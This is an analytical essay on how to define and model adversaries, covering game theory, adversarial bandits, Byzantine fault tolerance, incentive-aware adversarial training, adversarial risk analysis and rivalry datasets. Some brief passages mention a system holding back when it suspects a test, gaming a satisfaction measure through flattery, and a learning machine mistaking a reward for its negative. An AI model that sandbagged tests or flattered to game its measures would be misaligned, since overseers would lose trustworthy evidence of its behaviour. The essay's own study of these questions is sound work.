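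This opponent describes only how the chooser behaves, not the world. Someone who avoids Ellsberg's unknown urn chooses as if its contents would change to make her lose, but somebody filled the urn before she bet. Similarly, the trader's decision to stay at home is no evidence that the other trader would have blocked the road. Fitted values of θ = 10 and β = −0.1 use the same formula, but θ describes the chooser's behaviour and β the other party's.

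Her choices may not even show that she distrusts her guess. A woman with θ = 10 who values money at face value ranks all bets on the road in exactly the same order as an expected-utility maximiser who trusts the even guess but dislikes risk, with a utility of −e^(−x/10) for an income of x. Both value the stall at 3.80. Strzalecki shows that we can tell them apart by adding a gamble with known odds. If the toss of a fair coin pays 10 or nothing, the woman who dislikes risk values it at 3.80, while the one who distrusts her guess values it at 5.

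We can explain cautious choices without imagining a hostile Nature. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Xia, 2020) derives a broad class of cautious preferences from a leader-follower game between two selves of the same person. If this game accounts for the choices as well as a hostile Nature does, we can't tell from the choices which explanation is right.

### Guarantees against any opponent

Computer scientists often want a procedure that works against any opponent, and they define the opponent only by what it can do. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire found one for slot machines in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), without assuming anything about how the machine sets its rewards.

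The program keeps a weight for each arm and usually chooses arms in proportion to the weights, with a little extra randomness so that every arm always has some chance of being chosen. After each pull, it divides the reward by the probability with which it had chosen that arm, then raises the arm's weight according to the result. This division compensates for how rarely the program observes rewards from arms it is unlikely to choose. Because the choice is random, an opponent who knows the program still can't know which arm it will pull.

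With K arms, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the program's average total falls short of the best single arm's total by at most

2.63 √(T K log K).

For two arms and 100,000 rounds, the program wins on average at most about 980 fewer rewards than it would by always playing the better arm. If the reward was behind arm 2 in 60% of the rounds, the program would average at least 59,000 rewards, while tossing a coin would average 50,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards that the machine fixes in advance, whether the sequence is random or designed to make the program lose.

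Comparing a player's winnings with those of the best single arm means less against an opponent that reacts, because the comparison uses the rewards the machine actually placed. When the player chooses by coin toss, the friendly machine with β = 1 puts the reward behind arm 2 in 60% of rounds, so the best single arm has a record of 60%. If she had committed to arm 2, she would have won 80%. A program can therefore nearly match the best arm's record and still win less than it would have by committing to that arm.

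*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, gives a similar guarantee for groups. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who can send any message to anyone. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order. The generals stand for computers, and a traitor may be a computer with a hardware fault such as a loose wire.

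If the generals can only pass on what they have heard, no method works against m traitors unless there are at least 3m + 1 generals. With three generals and one traitor, a lieutenant might hear "attack" from the commander while the other lieutenant reports having heard "retreat". Either the commander or the other lieutenant could be lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. With four generals, each lieutenant can compare three reports and take the majority. If the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, they can reach agreement with any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order.

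The requirement depends on what the traitors can do, whatever their motives. This suits an engineer who has to build a system before knowing what will go wrong with it. But the protection takes more computers than would be needed if a faulty computer could fall silent but never send false messages.

### What it costs to ignore goals

In *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, Collins and Brown (2020) studied how much a defender loses by preparing for the worst case. In their model, the agents in a network each choose between two conventions, x and y, such as two messaging apps. Two linked agents get 1 + α each if both choose x and 1 each if both choose y, and anyone who chooses y also loses a small amount p. An operator decides which agents to link, aiming to maximise their total payoff. An adversary then plants k impostors, who each pose as one agent's neighbour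 and always choose y. A connected group switches to y once it has at least mα + np impostors, where m is its number of links and n its number of agents.

The adversary may be *malicious*, in which case it tries to lower the total payoff as far as it can, or an *advertiser*, which tries to get as many agents as possible to choose y. Suppose the operator has 200 agents and 100 links, with α = 0.9 and p = 0.6. Without an attack, the total payoff is 380. The operator could join 101 agents in a line, pack all the links into a dense cluster of 15 agents, or link the agents in 100 separate pairs. The line and the cluster leave the remaining agents isolated. Applying Collins and Brown's formulas gives these totals:

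| Network | 100 impostors, malicious | 100 impostors, advertiser | 200 impostors, malicious | 200 impostors, advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 320.6 | 320.6 | 110 | 110 |
| Cluster | 190.4 | 320 | 130.4 | 269 |
| Pairs | 281 | 281 | 182 | 182 |

With 100 impostors, the line is the best of the three against either adversary, so the operator doesn't need to know which one it will face. With 200, the pairs are best against a malicious adversary and the cluster is best against an advertiser. An operator who chooses the pairs to guard against malice but faces an advertiser gets 182 instead of 269, about a third less.

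The cluster works against an advertiser because converting its 15 agents takes 99 impostors, who could instead convert 99 isolated agents. A malicious adversary prefers the cluster, because converting it lowers the total by 189, while converting the isolated agents lowers it by only about 59.

Collins and Brown prove that against a weak adversary, the line comes within 2p of the best possible total if the adversary is malicious. They also show that the proportion lost by preparing for malice and meeting an advertiser shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is now the total number of links. The adversary stops being weak in this sense at 151 impostors in the example above and at 117 in one of their own. They show that the operator can then achieve much more against an advertiser than against a malicious adversary, up to a second threshold of 269 impostors in the example above and 183 in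 theirs. The table shows that choosing the wrong defence can lead to a large loss, but this theorem doesn't measure that loss directly, because it compares the best defences against the two adversaries. Beyond 269 impostors, the pairs are the best of the three networks against both adversaries, so knowing the adversary's goal helps only in the middle range.

A similar drawback appears in image recognition. Small, chosen changes to a picture can make a program mislabel it. The usual defence, called adversarial training, trains the program on the most damaging changes an opponent could make, and counts any wrong label as a success for the opponent. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, object that real opponents usually want something more specific. A seller, for example, may want a product to look more expensive, but would gain nothing by making it look cheaper.

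One method trains the program against a set of aims the opponent might have, and protects it against the most harmful aim in that set. This is adversarial training if the set includes every possible aim, and ordinary training with no defence if the set is empty. Gilboa and Schmeidler use a set of probability distributions in a similar way, judging each choice by its worst expected outcome across the set.

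They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. One kind of opponent wanted only mistakes within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and another wanted only mistakes between categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. The table shows the percentage of pictures that one type of network labelled correctly.

| Defence used in training | No attack | Opponent wants mistakes within a category | Opponent wants mistakes between categories | Opponent wants any mistake |
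|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against any mistake | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Against mistakes within a category | 78.9 | 52.5 | not reported | 40.7 |
| Against mistakes between categories | 85.1 | not reported | 73.4 | 33.4 |

A defence that assumes the opponent wants mistakes between categories gains 6 points when the assumption is true and about 5 points when nobody attacks. If the opponent wants any mistake it can get, this narrower defence loses 12 points. A vision transformer, another type of network, gained 13 points from the narrower defence when the assumption was right and lost 20 when it was wrong. When Ehrenberg and colleagues gave the first network the one wrong label that an opponent wanted for each kind of picture, the average gain over adversarial training was between 6 and 10 points.

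Knowing that the opponent wants mistakes within a category helps less, by about 3 points, because the most damaging attacks also tend to stay within a category. A dog, for example, looks more like a cat than like a truck. Ehrenberg and colleagues remark that such an opponent acts "as if" it were adversarial without being so. A defender who assumes malice loses little when the opponent's own interests lead it to do nearly what a malicious one would.

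### Modelling the opponent's decision

*Adversarial risk analysis* makes the most use of what the affected party believes about the other side. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced it in 2009, as *Insider threat modeling* (2019) recounts, to overcome the shortcomings of two older methods. Conventional risk analysis is meant to help one party decide, but it treats the dangers that party faces as if they couldn't think. Game theory allows for an opponent who thinks, but it usually assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that the other knows its own. That is implausible for enemies, who have good reason to conceal them.

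The method advises only one side. According to Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, she should choose the option d that maximises

Σ U(d, a) π(a),

where π(a) is the probability she gives to the opponent's action a. This is ordinary expected utility, and the difficult part is finding π. She does it by working through the opponent's decision from his side, putting a probability distribution on everything she doesn't know about him:

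1. Draw a possible set of payoffs and beliefs for him at random from those distributions.
2. Work out what he would do if he had them.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often each action comes up.

In the fair example, suppose the other trader acts as if he adds w times her payoff to his own, and she thinks w is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Blocking the road would cost him 4 in lost sales and take 10 from her, so if he expects her to be at the fair, he will block it only when w is below −0.4. She gives this a 30% chance, so the stall is worth 7 to her on average and she rents it. She should stay at home only if the chance of a blocked road is above 60%.

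His choice also depends on what he expects her to do. If he thinks she is as likely to stay at home as to go, blocking takes only 5 from her on average, so he will block only if w is below −0.8. The chance that he blocks then falls to 10%, and the stall is worth 9 to her. To estimate how likely he thinks she is to go, she may have to work out how he imagines her decision, and so on. Each extra level of this reasoning requires more guesses. Banks and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people rarely go beyond two levels, and they recommend stopping when she has no more information to use.

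She may also be unsure whether he calculates at all. The method lets her combine several theories of how he decides. If she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that he reasons as above, expecting her at the fair, and a one-third chance that he blocks the road out of habit on half of all fair days, the chance of a blocked road is about 37% and the stall is worth 6.3. She could instead use his record. If he blocked the road at two of the last ten fairs, and she starts by counting one imaginary fair with the road blocked and one with it open, the chance is 3 in 12 and the stall is worth 7.5. This estimate needs no theory of his aims, but it assumes that he will go on as before.

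Banks and colleagues also describe an auction in which Daphne and Apollo make sealed bids for a book. Daphne values it at $175. She expects Apollo to bid 90% of his own valuation, which she thinks is between $140 and $200, most likely about $170. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves her with less profit. On these beliefs, her best bid is about $156, which has a 61% chance of winning and an expected profit of $11.50. Banks and colleagues give $161.67 as the best bid, but this doesn't follow from their figures and would earn about $10.26 on average. Wald's rule wouldn't help Daphne choose, because in the worst case Apollo bids $180 and she makes nothing with any bid up to $175.

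The method's answer can be no better than the beliefs that go into it. If the trader had thought that w was equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 0, she would have put the chance of a blocked road at 80% and stayed at home. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that every version of the method takes considerable effort, but report that its recommendations tend to be more robust than those of game theory when the inputs are uncertain. That is plausible, since game theory usually relies on a single estimate of the opponent's payoffs, but their overview gives no figures. The two approaches agree in some cases. If the defender moves first and the attacker sees her move, adversarial risk analysis gives the same answer as a standard game-theoretic treatment of uncertainty about the attacker.

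### When to expect the worst

A cautious player gives up little in strictly competitive games, where an opponent who plays to win acts the same as one who plays to hurt, which is why chess programs used minimax search. But Albrecht and Stone (2018) note in their survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, that researchers realised that even in chess a program could do better by exploiting a particular opponent's weaknesses. A player who sets a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid trades some safety for a better chance of winning against someone who usually falls for such traps.

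Outside such games, the choice depends on how confident she is about the other side's goals and how much harm each mistake would do. In the network with 200 impostors, the cluster gives a higher average total than the pairs unless the operator thinks malice is at least 63% likely. For the image classifier, suppose the opponent wants either mistakes between categories or any mistake at all. Preparing only for mistakes between categories is then the better choice if the chance that this is the opponent's aim is above about two thirds. The worst-case and maxmin rules are most useful when she can't put even a rough probability on the opponent's aims, which both calculations require. They also suit losses from which she couldn't recover, because one such loss would ruin her even if the average result were good.

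A model of the opponent can also go out of date. Albrecht and Stone note that many modelling methods assume the other agent's behaviour is fixed, and that predictions can be very unreliable if the modeller doesn't know what the agent bases its decisions on. An opponent who discovers the model has a reason to change, just as one who suspects a test has a reason to hold back. Designers of a widely used program face a related problem because they must choose one defence, which many different opponents will then try to get round.

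A defender can hedge by training mainly against the expected opponent and partly against others. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on a program that labels pictures, using opponents who each wanted one particular wrong label for each kind of picture. When the guess about the opponent was right, the program did better than one trained adversarially, even if 80% of its training was spread over other possible opponents. Against the opponent it was least prepared for, it did worse than the adversarially trained program, even if its training gave the expected opponent no special weight. Training against a mixture of opponents protects the program on average, which is a weaker guarantee than preparing for the worst of them.

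## The case for leaving motives out, and the errors it allows

A defender who trains against a mixture of opponents chooses a defence without deciding what any one of them wants. Soares (2023), in *Enemies vs Malefactors*, argues that communities should protect themselves from their own members in a similar way. He wrote after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, when members of the effective altruism movement were arguing about whether the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to exploit them or had tried to do good and been reckless. Soares thinks most harmful people follow incentives towards what they can take from others and tell themselves stories in which each step is justified, so neither description fits them.

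If people who do harm often mean well, looking for malice is a poor way to find them. Motives are hard to observe and easy to deny, sometimes sincerely, even when they shape a person's conduct. Even a mind-reader might find mostly good faith, so a community that waited for proof of ill will would often wait too long. Soares suggests calling anyone with a pattern of ill effects a *malefactor*, whatever the person intended, and keeping *enemy* for people with explicit ill intent, such as spies.

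The argument also depends on what the verdict is for. Someone choosing a precaution needs to know how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose a landlord has two lodgers, each with a 1% chance of burning down the house this year, one through malice and the other by smoking in bed. Either risk gives him the same reason to move his valuables out. The motive matters only if it changes how well a precaution works. A smoke alarm, for example, would help with the smoker, but the malicious lodger might disconnect it.

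Courts have a different task, because they decide whom to punish. Commenters on Soares's post point out that many crimes require a guilty mind, and that US law commonly recognises four degrees of it: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Without a confession, courts have to infer these from the defendant's conduct. Strict liability offences require no guilty mind, and one commenter reads Soares as proposing that communities treat harmful people on that basis. This seems reasonable for precautions but much less so for punishments. For example, a sailing club doesn't have to accuse a member of anything to stop lending her boats after she has sunk two of them.

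### When a description becomes an accusation

The other members may still take the ban as an accusation. One reader of Soares's post objected that calling catastrophically incompetent people "maleficent" makes them sound malevolent and could encourage witch hunts. The reader also warned that people fight over a word's boundaries when the word directly triggers some response. Another replied that ignoring Soares's message is the greater danger, since people who believe they mean well also start witch hunts. Soares admits that he doesn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without harming innocent people, and that stronger defences might not catch many more of the guilty.

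The reader who worried about witch hunts also suggested a partial remedy, replacing a loaded word with many smaller distinctions so that little depends on any one of them. Behavioural tests make this possible. "He blocked the square on nine days, each time earning 4 less than he would have by competing" is harder to use as an insult than "adversary", and the other trader would learn more from it.

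Soares also hopes to avoid a double standard. People ascribe bad intentions more readily to their enemies than to their allies, so a rule based on motives lets allies get away with more. But a rule based on harm requires agreement about what counts as harm. A commenter gives the example of abortion, where opponents believe the other side is murdering babies, and supporters believe the opponents are violating women's ownership of their own bodies. If each side punished harmful acts regardless of intent, they would end up fighting each other. More evidence about anyone's conduct wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which conduct is harmful.

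### Whether motives predict what comes next

Motives would still be worth knowing if they helped to predict conduct. A commenter who used to race bicycles describes a teammate who accepted a drink of water from a rider on another team, then threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. The team penalised him severely and nearly expelled him. But the person deciding whether to expel him talked to him first, and found that he hadn't understood how badly he was breaking the sport's norms. He seemed genuinely sorry and behaved much better afterwards. If the team had looked only at his record, it would have expelled someone who was about to reform.

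Stopping when told is also behaviour, however. Another commenter proposes calling harm *algorithmically* intentional if it persists despite correction and keeps pushing events in the same direction, whatever the person consciously thinks. A mistake that doesn't recur after correction is probably honest. An assessor can therefore warn the cyclist and record what he does next, without asking what he was thinking when he threw the bottle.

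This reply answers most of the objection. But the assessor has to wait to learn how someone responds to a warning, which is too risky if a second offence could kill someone. With a reliable report of the person's motives, the assessor would know sooner. Understanding the cyclist also helped his teammates learn things they would not have learned by watching him. A new member could race for most of a season without grasping the norms, and the team had put too little effort into teaching those norms.

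The assessor also has to decide what counts as stopping. One comment describes a colleague who kept hurting people while trying to help them think more rationally. Each time the colleague corrected one fault, a new one appeared, so an assessor who checked only whether the same mistake recurred would have cleared the colleague every time. Even a complete change of conduct isn't conclusive. Another commenter notes that an intelligent psychopath could respond to a warning exactly as an innocent person would.

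One reader asked why people evolved to care so much about intentions if intentions are a poor guide to choosing allies. The reply was that evolution also favoured people who hid their intentions well, here by not being conscious of them. This is speculative, but it would explain why people are eager to look for malice even though they are unreliable at detecting it.

### How many of the people flagged are hostile

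Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few parties are hostile. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 parties are hostile, and that a test flags 90% of the hostile ones and 5% of the rest. It flags 18 of the 20 hostile parties and 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 flagged parties, or about 27%, are hostile. The table shows how this share changes with the other assumptions when the detection rate stays at 90%.

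| Hostile parties | False-alarm rate | Flagged out of 1,000 | Share of these that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 52 | 3% |
| 2% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 10% | 5% | 135 | 67% |

Whether 27% is enough depends on how flagged parties are treated. The test flags 2.7 innocent parties for every hostile one, so acting on the result is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a hostile party is at least 2.7 times the harm of treating an innocent one as hostile. A shopkeeper who asks flagged customers to pay in advance does very little harm to the innocent ones, but expelling people from their profession would require a far better test.

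A warning can serve as a second test. Suppose that the 49 innocent parties have made honest mistakes, and that 90% of them would stop if warned, compared with only 20% of the hostile parties. About 14 hostile and 5 innocent parties would then continue, raising the hostile share to about 75%. But some innocent parties continue because they are right to. If that is true of half of the 49, the hostile share rises only to about 35%.

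A definition based on behaviour can wrongly count surgeons, critics and honest competitors as adversaries. A surgeon whose patient must stay in bed for six weeks has reduced what the patient can do in that time, by almost any measure. The assessor can avoid calling the surgeon an adversary by looking a year ahead or by checking that the patient agreed to the operation. A scientist loses a publication when a critic finds an error in her proof, but the critic may have saved her reputation. Looking further ahead doesn't clear a trader who cuts his prices, because he keeps taking customers from his rivals for as long as he stays in business. To clear him, the assessor has to choose a baseline that allows for fair competition, or check whether he gave anything up to harm them.

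Flatterers cause the opposite error. An adviser who praises every scheme an investor proposes keeps her happy until her money runs out. If the measure is her satisfaction, he will score better than an honest adviser who upsets her. A hostile party who knows the measure has a reason to do well on it. One commenter on Soares's post sarcastically welcomes a world with "no gameable cultural impressions" of what a malefactor looks like.

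Repeating the test doesn't help much if the errors have a common cause. A commenter suggests that agreement among many people who say someone treated them badly is strong evidence, but notes that they might all be applying the same mistaken standard. For example, twenty patients who judge a surgeon by how they feel the next morning will all complain, even if their operations went well.

### Hostility that has had no occasion to show

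A test based on past acts cannot distinguish a party that would never do harm from one that would but has not had the chance. Suppose a clerk would empty the office safe if he knew the combination. As long as he doesn't know it, his record is as clean as an honest colleague's.

One solution is to define an adversary by its *dispositions*, meaning what it would do in circumstances that may never arise. The clerk then already counts as an adversary. But nobody can observe what he would do, and motives were left out of the definition because they are equally hidden. The new definition is also too broad as it stands, because most people would do serious harm in some circumstances, such as under threat of death.

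The assessor can narrow the definition by weighting each circumstance by how likely it is. Suppose the safe holds £10,000 and the clerk has a 1% chance of learning the combination this year. His expected theft is £100. A colleague who takes £5 worth of stamps every week will take £260 over the same year, so the colleague is the bigger problem for now. If the firm is about to promote the clerk and give him the combination, his expected theft rises to £10,000. Hidden dispositions therefore matter most when someone is about to gain new powers. That is also when his record is least useful, because it dates from before he had them.

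The employer could create a chance to steal by leaving marked banknotes on a desk, but a clerk who is waiting to steal from the safe would leave them alone, just as the machine held back when the prizes were small.

### Inferring goals from choices

The employer might instead try to work out what the clerk wants and predict his conduct from that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this requires assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which rates each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer can learn at most the policy

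π = p(R),

and has to infer both p and R from it. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The proof is very short, because one can always choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

The table gives three explanations of the trader who wrecks the day's trade. All of them fit his conduct perfectly.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| His own profit minus three times hers | He picks the option that gives him the most of what he wants |
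| Three times her profit minus his own | He picks the option that gives him the least of what he wants |
| Nothing in particular | He blocks the square whatever he wants |

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the last two explanations if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, though most people would dismiss both as needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann use this measure, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description. To turn the first explanation into the second, a program only has to reverse what the trader wants and how he chooses, so the two are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. Explanations like the third, in which the planner ignores the reward, are among the simplest that fit.

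They also conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than these strange ones. People's biases are detailed, and a full account of someone's aims and biases would have to include those details. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can affect how much that person will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The support for this conjecture is mostly qualitative, but the result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on it.

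People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct, which they did not learn from observation. The estimates of ill will in earlier sections relied on one such assumption, that the operator of the two-armed machine tends to choose what he prefers, so that λ is positive. When he gets a fixed fee, β = λw, so a negative β indicates ill will only if λ is positive. An operator who wished the player well but consistently did the opposite of what he preferred would produce the same β.

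The estimate of β is unaffected, and the player has the same reason to toss a coin against either operator. The ambiguity is more dangerous for a helper than for a defender. Armstrong and Mindermann were considering machines that learn what people want in order to provide it. Such a machine could do enormous damage if it mistook a reward for its negative. A defender who made the same mistake would still predict the same conduct, and so choose the same precautions.

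Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't entirely justify leaving motives out, though, because they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. An assessor knows only a few acts and has to guess the rest. If the trader blocks the square out of spite, he may stop when the other trader moves to another town, whereas he may carry on if he does it out of habit. To choose between these predictions, the assessor needs either an assumption about how people usually behave or a chance to see what he does after the other trader leaves. A definition can leave motives out, but the person applying it will often have to guess at them to predict what the adversary will do next.

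### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They discuss MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal. By this definition, a mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze is directed towards cheese.

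Rajcic and Søgaard ask which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might also be eating the cheese to stop others from having it, which would be hostility rather than self-interest. If every route leads to the same place, the mouse's behaviour reveals nothing about its goal, because a purposeful mouse and one that wanders at random end up equally well off. When two mice compete, one that turns away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and its rival can't tell which without a theory of how the first mouse reasons.

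Looking inside a system may not reveal its motives either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that systems don't encode goals directly, but the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that these programs couldn't find the goals in the raw weights. Running each network on both tasks might have shown which one it had learned, in which case its behaviour would have been better evidence than its weights.

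They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the model someone uses to study it. They accept such measures as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions are appropriate.

If this is right, it is a bigger problem for a definition that requires intent to harm than for a behavioural one, because it makes the actor's goal depend partly on who is describing him. As-if claims are less affected, since they concern only the fit between conduct and an aim, but the argument still limits them. An assessor who says that the trader acts as if he wanted to ruin the other trader should state what options and level of competence the claim assumes he had, and which other aims would fit his conduct equally well. Another assessor with a different model may disagree without being wrong, which matters a lot if the trader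 could lose his stall because of the verdict.

Some behavioural claims, such as those about how much he cost her and how much profit he gave up, attribute no aim to the actor. These claims are safer, but they still depend on a model of his options and of her goals. She may care about today's takings or about keeping her stall for ten years, and which it is can be as hard to settle as what the mouse wants.

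### State rivalries, coded in two ways

Political scientists have classified the same rivalries, meaning lasting hostile relationships between two states, both by conduct and by states of mind. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify rivalries from *militarised interstate disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. They call a rivalry *enduring* if it includes at least six such disputes over at least 20 years (Oh 2013, *Understanding Contemporary Interstate Rivalries*). *The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl 2006) extended the list to 2001 and added criteria, including whether the disputes were linked.

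Thompson (1995) argued for using decision-makers' perceptions instead. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson count two states as *strategic* rivals if their leaders have singled each other out as competitors and enemies who pose an actual or potential military threat, even if the states have never had a militarised dispute. The table compares the main lists, including *tss_rivalries*, a data file based on a later book by Thompson and others.

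| List | Evidence | Period | Number of rivalries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diehl and Goertz | Disputes | 1816–1992 | 1,166, of which 63 enduring |
| Klein and colleagues | Disputes | 1816–2001 | 290, of which 115 enduring |
| Colaresi and colleagues | Perceptions | 1816–2000 | 173 |
| *tss_rivalries* | Perceptions | 1494–2020 | 264 |

The lists overlap little. According to Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, Colaresi and colleagues compared their list with five others and found only 23 rivalries on all six, although some of the remaining cases overlapped in part. Those 23 are 8% of the 290 on the longest list. Some of the disagreement comes from the lists' different lengths, since a list of 173 can cover at most 60% of a list of 290.

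The choice between conduct and perceptions explains only part of the remaining disagreement, because researchers who judge by conduct can still disagree about what counts as a rivalry. The other five lists all rely on disputes, and Cox attributes the low agreement largely to differences in how researchers count disputes, how many they require and how close together in time the disputes must be. Peru and Chile are rivals on the lists by Klein and colleagues and by Colaresi and colleagues, but not on an earlier dispute-based list by Goertz and Diehl.

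Some disagreements between the lists do come from the kind of evidence they use. The United States and Haiti are rivals on the list by Klein and colleagues but not on the one based on perceptions. Colaresi and colleagues hold that the United States occupied Haiti because it had interests in Haitian politics, not because it saw Haiti as a threat. Leaving the pair out makes sense for a study of mutual competition, but an assessor acting for Haiti would hardly care whether the United States felt threatened, because the occupation happened regardless.

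Considering how states perceive each other helps to exclude honest competitors. France and Germany have competed for leadership in Europe since 1955, but Colaresi and colleagues don't count them as strategic rivals in this period because neither sees the other as a military threat.

Perceptions can also reveal hostility that has not led to force. In *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues chose the perception-based list for this reason. They were studying treaties that make surprise attacks less likely, such as agreements to limit weapons or exchange military information. If a treaty works so well that two mistrustful states never fight, a list based on disputes leaves them out, along with some of the best evidence that such treaties work.

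But this method records what each side's leaders believed about the other, not the actor's motives, and leaders can be wrong. Colaresi and colleagues accept that, with hindsight, one could argue that the Soviet Union was much less competitive than it seemed. They reply that, for their purposes, how decision-makers saw the threat at the time is what matters. That is reasonable for explaining how those decision-makers behaved, but an assessor who wants to know whether a state was dangerous can't rely on its rival's fears.

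Dispute-based lists have a different weakness when researchers use them to predict disputes. *This Functionality is Now in {peacesciencer}* (2019), a blog post about rivalry data, warns that the result may be a tautology. Suppose two states have six disputes in 20 years and a researcher labels them rivals from the first one. The label will then "predict" the other five, but only because the researcher used those five to assign it. Cox notes that the political scientist D. Scott Bennett avoided this in some of his later work by counting two states as rivals only after they had had the required number of disputes. Researchers can then test the prediction using only later disputes.

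The list based on perceptions appears good at identifying states that go to war. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008) reports that strategic rivals opposed each other in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816, and in 21 of the 23 since 1945. These are detection rates, like the 90% in the base-rate example, so a government can't infer from them how likely a given rival is to attack. That depends on how many rivals never go to war. Researchers who code past perceptions may also be influenced by knowing which states later fought.

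Deciding when a rivalry has ended is even harder. Oh notes that researchers who rely on disputes conventionally declare a rivalry over after 10 to 15 years without one. He calls that period highly arbitrary and asks what they should conclude if a dispute breaks out just afterwards. Peru and Ecuador fought a war in 1941, came close to war in 1981 and 1991, and fought again in 1995. By that rule, an assessor who counted only these events would have declared the rivalry over by the late 1950s. Colaresi and colleagues report that Peru thought the 1941 war had settled the border, while Ecuadorians disagreed and resented how Peru had forced the result on them.
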